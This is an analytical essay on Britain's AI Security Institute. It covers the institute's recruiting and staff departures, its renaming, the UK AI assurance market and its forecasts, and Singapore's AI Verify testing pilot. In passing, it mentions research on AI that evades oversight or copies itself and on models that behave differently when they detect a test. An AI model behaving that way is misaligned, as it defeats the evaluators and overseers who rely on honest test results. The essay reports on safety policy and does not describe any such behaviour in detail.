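He also announced that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI would let Britain use their models for research and safety work, Mobile World Live reported. Within weeks the government backed the speech by setting up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which CSET would call a sunk cost. In an answer to a parliamentary question recorded by Parallel Parliament, the technology ministry said the taskforce then had 14 researchers. In its first 11 weeks the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

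In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading companies agreed that the risks of advanced AI were significant and that testing mattered. At the summit he announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Growth was part of the justification from the beginning. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, opens its introduction with what AI could do for productivity, health and public services.

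Britain still does not have the regulation in Sunak's slogan. Rough (2026) records in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the government has not passed the law on the most powerful models that Labour promised in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no power to make a company hand over a model. Sunak's government created an institute that tests AI but does not regulate it. That was easier for companies to accept, but they can also stop cooperating when they like.

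### What the institute offers researchers

The institute grew from 14 researchers in the taskforce to more than 30 by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, and The Star puts its total government backing at £360 million, enough for between five and six years at that rate. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, which few academic researchers could get.

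Although the institute pays well for the British civil service, its salaries are low for the AI field. According to The Star, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Fortune (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, roughly 50 times as much. Those researchers are an extreme case, so the usual gap must be smaller. Still, many of the institute's staff have turned down packages worth millions, and some of them call the job a "tour of duty".

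The government has been willing to make exceptions to its pay scales for a few people. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a research chief at £230,000 to £240,000 (*Chief Research Officer*) and a director at £100,000 to £162,500 (*Director AISI*). The research chief would earn at least £67,500 more than the director who leads the institute alongside them.

Hiring rules were another obstacle. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), but open competition for a government job takes much longer. The Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, can exempt some posts from open competition. In a pilot, it let the institute fill a small number of exempt posts without seeking approval for each person, provided that candidates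 had technical and behavioural interviews and the institute reported whom it had hired. The Commission later raised the number of posts the institute could fill this way and extended the method to other public bodies.

These exemptions last for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom the institute hired in April 2025 under a 24-month temporary approval. This way of hiring builds in some turnover, so a departure after two years does not necessarily mean that something went wrong.

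Foreigners can apply for most research jobs at the AI Security Institute, which can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Not every role needs security clearance, but those that do favour people who already live in Britain. The two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten.

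The institute's most distinctive attraction is probably its access to unreleased models, which researchers could otherwise usually study only by working for the company that built them. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Staff see less of how companies build the models. The institute advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but according to The Star, the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained.

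The institute's access to new models is also insecure. In September 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The developers restored access after 17 days. A short interruption does little harm to a research programme, but this one showed prospective recruits that Britain does not control the access that makes the job unusual.

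In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, both to hire more people and to work with its American counterpart, according to a timeline from the AI Security Institute. The office was a sensible way to recruit researchers who would not leave California, but opening it also implied that London could not attract everyone the institute wanted.

In October 2024 the institute also offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 each to study how society can withstand AI's risks, and 20 applicants succeeded. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world. Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, wrote that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising, which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17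 million. The number of applications shows that researchers abroad know the institute and want its money, but they do not have to come to Britain to spend it.

### Why Geoffrey Irving joined

Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is the institute's best-known technical recruit. When the AI Safety Institute announced his appointment in February 2024, it presented him as a sign of the talent it was drawing from industry. In the same announcement, it praised Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

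In *Why I joined AISI*, published in October 2024, Irving gives two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed a clearer view of the risks to coordinate. He also thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior ones, than safety work inside companies. He asked many others for advice, and all but one favoured the institute.

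Irving also gave a more personal reason. Safety research inside a company makes systems safer but also speeds up AI development, and he had hoped that the benefit outweighed the danger. He still thought the arguments for such work were often right but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* quotes him as saying that even companies that want to put safety first can't easily do so.

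He could also choose his own work. When he asked what he would do if others were already handling testing, a staff member asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and joined the British delegation to the AI summit in Seoul.

Irving was recruiting when he wrote this and ended by inviting readers to apply, but his account still supports part of the claim that a safety institute attracts researchers. He moved because a government had built a body with influence and technical staff. Rough describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and in early 2024 Irving had few other governments to choose from. His reasons don't depend on Britain having lighter taxes, better universities or a promising AI industry,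 so a similar body elsewhere might have suited him equally well.

That early advantage has shrunk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. This is good for safety, but researchers who want to work for a government can now choose among several.

### Who has left

Irving had left by October 2026. The witness list for a parliamentary committee hearing on 13 October (UK Parliament, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026) lists him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligent AI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's new director, appeared before the same committee that day.

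Resolution combined researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a smaller research group. Irving's co-founders from the institute include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. More of the team followed. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, California, though some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he has a rental contract in Berkeley.

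Money was part of the attraction. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from an American philanthropic funder, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate The Star used, the full sum is about £120 million, or nearly two years of the institute's budget. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution pays much more than non-profits and universities normally do, though it does not try to match the shares that frontier developers give their staff.

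This departure weakens the idea that sunk costs keep talent in place. Britain paid for the computers, the model access and the grants programme, and several people who had run the programme then used that experience to start an organisation in California. Their work may still benefit Britain, since Resolution intends to publish openly by default. The move might even be a gain for safety, but it is a loss as industrial policy because the jobs and philanthropic money went mainly to another country.

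The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back for personal reasons at the end of September from her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister. But she stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Tom Reed, who had worked mostly on testing models before release, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

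None of these people went straight to a frontier developer, although critics often worry about staff moving between government and the companies it tests. But they are only a handful of leavers with public profiles, and an engineer who joins Anthropic may go unnoticed. The institute does not appear to publish how many people leave or where they go. Its careers page still quotes Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, on how rewarding the work is.

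Companies lose people too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A government body that pays a small fraction of what these companies do could hardly expect to keep everyone, but a senior researcher may be worth hiring for two years.

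### Whether the researchers moved to Britain

Recruiting a famous researcher does not necessarily increase the number of AI researchers in Britain, because that person might have worked there anyway.

| Invented case | Researchers in Britain | Researchers employed by the British state |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from San Francisco to the institute in London | One more | One more |
| Moves from a company in London to the institute | No change | One more |
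| Stays in London for the institute instead of leaving for California | One more than otherwise | One more |
| Joins the institute's San Francisco office | No change | One more |
| Receives a grant for a team in Canada | No change | No change |

The second case understates the gain if the company fills the vacancy from abroad, and overstates the gain to the state if the recruit soon leaves.

Xander Davies is the clearest example of the first case. He is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads the team that tries to break AI systems' safeguards. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, described the staff as "drawn from around the world". That phrase could refer to their nationalities rather than where they lived when they were hired, since many foreign researchers were already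 living in London before the institute existed.

Many recruits probably belong to the second case. CEPA says the institute "poached top talent" from London-based DeepMind and other leading developers. The Star lists British intelligence agencies and universities among the sources of the institute's staff. Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor who sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, which turned out to cost him a great deal of money.

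Britain has therefore shown that a state can hire good AI researchers who could earn far more in industry. Politicians usually claim that the institute also attracted many of them to Britain, but the evidence for this is much weaker and does not prove it. Data on where recruits lived before they applied, and on how many visas the institute sponsored, would resolve much of the uncertainty, and the government must hold most of this data.

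It is even harder to show that the institute draws researchers to other employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a group of organisations that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, including GovAI, the testing company Apollo Research and the AI firm Faculty. But GovAI and Faculty are older than the institute, and their growth may owe as much to London's universities and DeepMind. CEPA argues the reverse, that Britain's thriving AI sector adds to the institute's credibility. The institute and the sector could each be helping the other, but in that case the sector's success is poor evidence of the institute's effect.

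People who move to London to work for a frontier developer are another separate group. They come for salaries, shares and the chance to build the newest models, and the institute plays a part only if it influenced the company's decision to open an office there. Counting them as recruits to British safety policy would assume that the policy attracted them, which the government still needs to prove.

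### From safety to security

Labour won the July 2024 election and put growth at the centre of its AI policy. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, set out measures to build computing capacity, attract companies and spread the use of AI. It kept the institute and added a commitment to support AI assurance. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the technology secretary summed up the plan's aim as creating one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation (Kyle, 2025).

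Sunak had presented safety in 2023 as something that would set Britain apart, whereas Peter Kyle presented it as a condition of growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then added that none of the promised prosperity was possible without reducing AI's risks. He told Axios (2025) that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". On 14 February he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

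The timing of the renaming gave reason for suspicion, because days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. Quinn saw the renaming as part of a shift already under way in America, where President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI risks. The British government announced the new name in a release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

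The new remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other parts of his department would handle these through a scheme to fund remedies for discrimination and its work on AI assurance. The institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team studying criminal misuse alongside the Home Office. It would test models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly.

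Kyle also told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is only partly right, because the institute's stated remit did shrink, even if most of the staff had been working on dangerous capabilities all along. When Sunak founded the institute, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

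The institute turned towards crime and defence much less sharply than its new name suggested, and loss of control stayed within its remit. Kyle cited a report led by Bengio to warn that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's research areas still include alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and AI that copies itself or evades oversight. It also kept some work on social effects, and in 2025 it published a study that found chatbots could change people's political opinions.

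Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the narrower remit would leave a range of harms unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. If he is right, and trust does increase adoption, the change is also bad for growth. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it would weaken Britain's ability to lead the global debate. The evidence so far is against that prediction, since other governments have continued to copy the institute.

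Khlaaf raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, on behalf of a research institute critical of the industry. She feared that work done "under the banner of security" would give AI systems superficial approval before the armed forces used them, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with companies. This criticism is the more serious one for a country that courts the firms it tests, because a government that wants a developer's investment and also depends on its goodwill for access to models has two reasons to avoid upsetting it. The institute has found flaws in every major model, which suggests that its researchers have not held back, but outsiders cannot check because it shares much of its work only with companies and certain government agencies.

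Others thought the government had not done enough to promote growth. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. The government did not take up the idea, and the institute remained a testing and research body. It has since moved closer to the centre of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists it under the Cabinet Office, and in November 2026 its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

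The new name does not seem to have driven researchers away, at least not quickly. After the change, the institute launched the Alignment Project and Irving stayed for more than a year. When he and his colleagues founded Resolution, they said alignment research needed a large organisation with a strong theoretical side and enough money to automate much of its work. They expected to raise the money more easily as one large organisation than as several small ones.

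## Britain's plan to build an AI assurance industry

Successive British governments have tested frontier models through the AI Security Institute, and have also hoped that AI assurance, in which private firms check AI systems for paying customers, would become an industry. In September 2025, ministers promised that a world-leading assurance market would make Britain "the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt AI", according to UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). They also included the plan in a press release aimed at investors, the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. The plan relies on the claims that trust makes people adopt AI and that testing is a business in its own right.

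### What an assurance firm sells

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), sorts the industry's products into two groups. One is advice, training and procedures for managing AI, and the other is technical tools for assessing it.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that ranks job applications, and a large employer will not buy it without an independent check for bias, so the company hires an assurance firm. The two firms first agree on the version to test, the kinds of job to cover and a pass mark. To pass, the software must shortlist women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men.

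The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the information an assurance firm may need to check a company's AI system, including its training data, outputs, algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company monitors and changes it. Some jobs require access to a model's inner workings, while others require only documents.

The testers run 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 comparable applications from women. The software shortlists 200 men and 140 women. It fails because the women's rate is only 70 per cent of the men's. The testers trace the problem to a penalty for gaps in employment, and the company removes it. A second run shortlists 190 men and 171 women, which raises the ratio to 90 per cent. The report gives the software version, the data and both results. It also lists what the testers did not examine, such as age and disability, and the employer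 decides whether the testing is enough.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, sells an AI assurance service. The service measures bias using an international standard, so that another tester could repeat the work.

Technical testing means running the applications through the software and measuring the results. Auditors compare evidence with agreed criteria and give an opinion. An audit can cover matters that no test of the software would reveal, such as whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking. Certifiers confirm in a certificate that a product, process, person or organisation meets a published standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a certified company could still sell biased software. Certifiers can seek accreditation from UKAS, the national body that checks their competence.

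### What the market study counted

DSIT estimated that the industry had 524 firms and 12,572 jobs in 2024. Its gross value added, the value of what it produced minus the value of the goods and services it used up, was about £1.01 billion. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain's AI assurance market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, and they account for about £360 million of the GVA. The other 440 are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. DSIT left out universities and charities because they do not sell commercial services.

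The £1.01 billion is a poor measure of independent checking. Developers are the largest group of suppliers as well as major customers, and the UK government concedes that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The specialists' £360 million is probably closer, though it includes advice and software as well as audits. Most specialists are small, but the average GVA per specialist is about £4.3 million, so a few larger firms probably produce much of the total.

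The industry's growth is also hard to judge. A government study in 2023 found 17 specialists, and DSIT cites the rise to its own count of 84 as evidence of rapid expansion, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The roadmap attributes a third count, 161 "UK-based assurance firms", to the 2024 study without reconciling it with either 84 or 524.

### Two forecasts for 2035

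| Forecast GVA in 2035 | Assumption | Growth a year from 2024 | Jobs, if GVA per job stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years | 18.5 per cent | 81,000 |
| £18.8 billion | Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption | 30 per cent | 234,000 |

The growth rates are calculated from the totals. For the lower forecast, 1.01 × (1 + *g*)¹¹ = 6.53, so *g* is about 18.5 per cent. The job figures are only illustrative and come from dividing each forecast by GVA per job in 2024, which was about £80,000.

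Frontier Economics, the consultancy that DSIT hired to size the market, explains the lower forecast of £6.53 billion in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. It extended recent growth and assumed that many of the market's present problems would persist. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the market could exceed that figure "if action is taken". If the consultancy is right, the market could reach £6.53 billion without much help, and the government should take credit only for growth beyond it. But young industries grow quickly from a small base, so it is optimistic to assume 11 more years at the same rate.

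The roadmap does not explain how the £18.8 billion was calculated. It says only that the market could reach that size if Britain overcame the present barriers to widespread adoption, a condition that Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, repeated in a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product" because demand for it depends on the use of AI. Anything that spreads AI, such as cheaper models or better-trained staff, would therefore enlarge the assurance market even if safety policy did not change.

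The forecast is also so large that companies would be unlikely to spend that much on assurance unless someone required it. Britain's entire AI sector contributed £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Assurance was equivalent to about 8.6 per cent of that, although the two totals overlap because some developers count in both. If the proportion stayed the same, assurance worth the forecast £18.8 billion would need an AI sector worth about £220 billion. If the AI sector instead grew by 18.5 per cent a year, it would reach about £76 billion, and assurance would have to equal a quarter of it.

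Lack of trust is only one barrier to AI adoption. The most common barriers are seeing no need for AI and lacking the skills to use it, and an audit report does little about either. The government's spending reflects this. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reported that in June 2026 the government announced £200 million to help businesses adopt AI. That is about 18 times what it had set aside for new assurance methods.

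### Four market failures and a roadmap

Frontier Economics identified four reasons why the market is smaller than it could be: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. All four could affect the firm that sells hiring software.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. An employer can't easily tell a careful audit from a cursory one, and the auditor can't see what the software company withholds. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that about 38 per cent of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm.

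A positive externality is a benefit to someone who does not pay for it. Applicants gain from a fair ranking, but the software company pays for the audit, so it will tend to buy less testing than is best for everyone. Uncertainty also reduces testing, since a company may not want to pay for an audit against rules that could change. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 43 per cent said they had limited understanding of regulation in Britain and elsewhere. Coordination fails when auditors, clients and standards bodies each wait for the others to choose a method, because a certificate nobody else recognises is worth little.

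The September 2025 roadmap responded with measures on quality, skills, access to information and innovation. To improve quality, ministers considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with individuals because there were still few technical standards and a certificate might imply agreement that did not exist. They also noted that a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, and that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

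This was a reasonable but slow choice. DSIT had promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it eight months late. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, the group meant to carry it out, began work nine months after publication under BCS, the professional body for computing. The trade association techUK described progress in *One year on* (2026), ahead of a meeting that September.

| Promised in September 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
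|---|---|
| Consortium to develop a profession | Launched in June 2026 |
| Voluntary code of ethics | In preparation |
| Skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| Guidance on the information auditors need | In preparation |
| £11 million innovation fund, open to applicants from spring 2026 | techUK still discussing its priorities "as it opens for applications" |

Most of the fund's money may already have gone to one organisation. In January 2026 DSIT announced a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax for a Centre for AI Measurement, to be run by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), DSIT's contract notice, shows that the ministry awarded the contract without competition because it judged that no other supplier could do the work. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and says it will deliver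 the fund's objectives, but DSIT did not mention the fund in the notice. If the contract comes out of the £11 million, about £500,000 remains for other organisations.

The money could still be well spent, because auditors need reliable ways to measure AI before anyone can compare their reports, and the centre is also responsible for helping companies develop assurance products. But a start-up that had expected to apply for a grant in the spring would have found it hard to plan. The centre scheduled its official launch for 10 November 2026, and NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* said the event would include details of future funding.

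By then, Andy Burnham's new government had decided to disband DSIT, the ministry behind the roadmap, and create a department that also covers business and trade, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. One peer warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI".

### Demand without a legal duty

Frontier Economics suggested five kinds of policy, including incentives for companies to buy assurance. The roadmap contains few such incentives. Most of it is about improving assurance, on the assumption that this will attract customers.

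There is some reason to expect demand for AI assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams write AI governance into contracts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, argues that companies may also buy assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations and win customers' trust.

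Insurers may one day become important customers for AI audits, but they would first need reports they could compare. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they claim, so they struggle to price the risk. Good audits could supply that information. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying such controls.

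DSIT's research suggests that much of the demand for AI assurance still comes from law or a sector's existing regulator. Demand is strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are used to outside checks. British customers increasingly look to foreign legislation, including the EU's AI Act and a New York law on bias audits, when they buy assurance. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk duties until December 2027 has therefore probably cost British auditors some business, or at least delayed it.

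Britain could introduce its own mandatory assurance standards. In a 2024 paper, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, recommended phasing them in over three years, with an agreement to align them with European and American standards. It estimated that British firms working on the safety and reliability of AI could bring in more than £18 billion a year by 2030, about the same as the government's higher forecast for 2035. Ministers have since adopted a similar figure but not the mandatory standards.

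The industry will probably still grow, because regulated companies will use more AI and their existing duties will apply to it. The government could also require assurance from its own suppliers, an idea DSIT raised in 2024 in connection with a self-assessment tool. Growth of 30 per cent a year for 11 years seems unlikely without a stronger source of demand. Shared international standards might help firms win work abroad, as some MPs hope.

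### Who pays the auditor

Clients choose their assurance firm, pay it and decide what it may see. If a firm charges £40,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years, a damaging report in the first year puts £160,000 of later fees at risk. A reputation for strictness could be worth more than that, but only if readers of its reports can tell strict firms from lenient ones, which at present they mostly cannot.

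BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* compares AI assurance with financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors. The comparison leaves out that large companies are legally required to have their accounts audited by registered auditors. By contrast, a company that dislikes a draft report on its AI can usually end the contract, publish nothing and hire someone else.

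The consortium's code of ethics will cover independence and accountability, probably with a register of those who follow it. The code is voluntary, so an auditor who breaks it could lose their listing and still keep working. One part of the market has firmer requirements. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a standard that sets out the skills and independence certifiers need. That standard applies to certificates for how a company manages AI, so it would not cover the bias test in the earlier example.

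Some of the organisations writing the new rules have a commercial interest in them. BSI is a consortium member and sells audits, while techUK leads the consortium's industry group and represents companies that build, buy and check AI. The consortium needs their experience, and its other members include the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. But an industry that writes its own code will be tempted to make it easy to comply with. A requirement to send the full report to the buyer or a regulator would probably do more for independence than a promise of good conduct.

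Independence also matters to the argument about trust. DSIT held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer. The sample is tiny, but if its view is common, the 225 developers in the market study add little to public confidence, although they contribute a good deal to the industry's GVA.

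### Business software and frontier risks

Most assurance has little to do with the dangers that led Britain to found its safety institute. A bias audit can show that hiring software treats women fairly, but not whether the general-purpose model underneath would help someone make a biological weapon or behaves differently when it detects a test. The assurance firm normally has access to its client's product but not to the developer's unreleased models. If the developer updates the model, even the bias result may no longer hold.

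Some of the work carries over because both kinds of tester need sound measurements and a way to examine a model without exposing trade secrets. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model while its owner keeps control of it. Commercial auditors could use the same technique. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) confirms that the innovation fund is also meant for highly capable systems. Much of the NPL centre's research is too.

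But the skills are not yet widespread among customers or suppliers. In DSIT's survey, 98 per cent of business leaders knew of risk assessments, but only 35 per cent knew of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A serious audit of a frontier developer would also have to examine how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and decides whether they are safe to release. Few firms could do that work, and only a few developers would need it. An assurance industry could reach £6.53 billion by checking software used by banks, hospitals and recruiters, even if no firm inspects a frontier model before its release.

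## Singapore: voluntary testing as part of the offer to companies

Singapore's government also wants the country to become a centre for AI assurance, and it organises more of the market than Britain's does. It publishes guides to testing, introduces companies to testers and accredits the testers. Taking part is voluntary, and the government presents the arrangement to foreign companies as a reason to build AI products in Singapore.

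In an update to its national AI strategy on 20 May 2026, the Singapore government listed a "trusted environment" among ten priorities. Together with data, computing power and skilled people, this was meant to make Singapore "a more compelling place to develop, test and scale AI solutions". The Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that courts foreign investors, makes a similar pitch in *Why Singapore is a hub in Asia for AI and tech innovation*, offering companies clear policies and a "facilitative regulatory environment". It has also used the accreditation of testers to appeal to investors, in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

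Ministers usually rely on the claim about adoption. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued in his opening keynote on day 2 of ATxSummit in 2025 that a lack of trust is a business risk, because a company becomes less competitive when its customers hesitate. The Edge Singapore reported that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told investors in 2026 that Singapore's appeal lay in its global connections and "our track record for trusted technology adoption".

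"Trusted" has several meanings in this material. *Singapore's AI ambitions*, an article on the EDB's website, describes the hope that Singapore will become a digital Switzerland that both American and Chinese companies trust. A company might value that neutrality, or the reliability of Singapore's courts, without caring about AI testing there.

### AI Verify and the assurance pilot

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released the AI Verify testing framework in 2022. Companies use it to assess their own AI systems against 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. In 2025 IMDA extended it to generative AI and published a guide matching it to the framework of NIST, the American standards body. According to the AI Verify Foundation, this makes it easier for companies operating in both countries to meet their safety obligations in each.

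The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA set up in 2023, had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026. It also offers Project Moonshot, free software that runs standard tests and simulated attacks on language models.

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. One aim was to enlarge the market for independent testing in Singapore and abroad, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a release from the digital ministry (MDDI). The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran it. Testers examined the whole application, not only the underlying model. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours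 of work over two to four weeks.

### Testing a hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application on Anthropic's Claude. The application summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended when each patient should return for another examination. The hospital wanted to use it widely without having staff check every summary, but was not sure its automated quality score was reliable enough.

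SoftServe, a digital consultancy, tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had supplied the correct answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes four checks:

1. SoftServe compared eight facts that the application took from each report, such as the number and size of polyps, with the experts' answers.
2. It compared the recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
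3. It checked that the facts were consistent. If a patient had no adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, the summary should not give a size for the largest one.
4. It ran the facts through American clinical guidelines, written as a computer program, to see whether the recommendation followed from them.

The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the application was wrong, but the general lessons are public. The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because several findings can lead to the same advice. For example, it might miscount a patient's polyps but correctly record one large enough to require an early return. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this kind of error, which could matter for the next patient.

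SoftServe also concluded that extracting one fact at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, though the case study's description of this comparison is unclear. SoftServe suggested that the application show the passage each fact came from, so that a doctor could check it quickly. A planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent did not take place during the pilot.

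One hundred reports are too few for a hospital that wants to stop checking every summary. If the application made a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of reports, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 reports (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The case study suggests 1,000 examples for later work, which would reduce that chance to about 0.004 per cent.

The foundation's main report on the pilot understates how much testing it takes to catch rare failures. In a guest article, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. If each prompt is an independent trial, 10,000 prompts would catch the failure only about 63 per cent of the time, and 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred.

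### The sandbox and the accredited testers

In July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A company applies, the foundation introduces it to possible testers, and the company and tester agree commercial terms. They then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication. By May 2026 the sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. These provide useful examples, but the market for testing is still small.

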